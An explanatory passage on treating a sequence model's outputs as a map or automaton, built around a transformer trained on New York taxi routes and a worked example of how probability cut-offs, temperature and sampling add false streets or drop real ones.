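Another approach treats a sequence model's output as a description of a map or, more generally, of an *automaton*, a set of states with rules about which moves are allowed in each. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York City. The networks almost always produced legal turns, but the maps that the researchers rebuilt from the networks' routes contained streets that don't exist, and the networks performed badly on detours.

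A sequence model gives some probability to nearly every token, so the observer needs a rule for which moves count as allowed. A simple rule is to accept any move whose probability is above a cut-off. Consider an invented example with two junctions, each with three legal turns and one illegal one. At junction A, the model gives the legal turns probabilities of 0.901, 0.08 and 0.015, and the illegal turn 0.004. At junction B, the model gives the legal turns probabilities of 0.97, 0.022 and 0.002, and the illegal turn 0.006.

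| Cut-off | Legal turns accepted at A | Illegal turns accepted at A | Legal turns accepted at B | Illegal turns accepted at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 |

A high cut-off deletes real streets, and a low one adds false ones. No cut-off gets junction B right, because the model gives the illegal turn a higher probability than one of the legal turns. A model trained on routes learns how often drivers take each turn, so a quiet street can appear as rarely in its output as a mistake.

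Temperature also changes the map. With the cut-off at 0.01, the map shows junction A's three legal turns at T = 1, only the most likely turn at T = 0.5, and all three legal turns plus the illegal one at T = 2.

An observer who can only sample routes must also choose between drawing false streets and missing real ones. Suppose 0.5% of a model's turns are illegal. About 39% of its 100-turn routes will then contain at least one illegal turn, and 10,000 such routes will contain about 5,000 illegal turns. If the observer draws a street for every turn that appears, the map may contain many false streets. Requiring a turn to appear several times before drawing it removes many of these mistakes, but also removes real streets that the model rarely uses.

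A list of allowed moves fully describes the dynamics of a street map, because each legal turn always leads to the same place. It would be a very weak description of the repair robot's dynamics, because a cut-off could show that an attempted repair may succeed or fail, but not that it succeeds 35% of the time.
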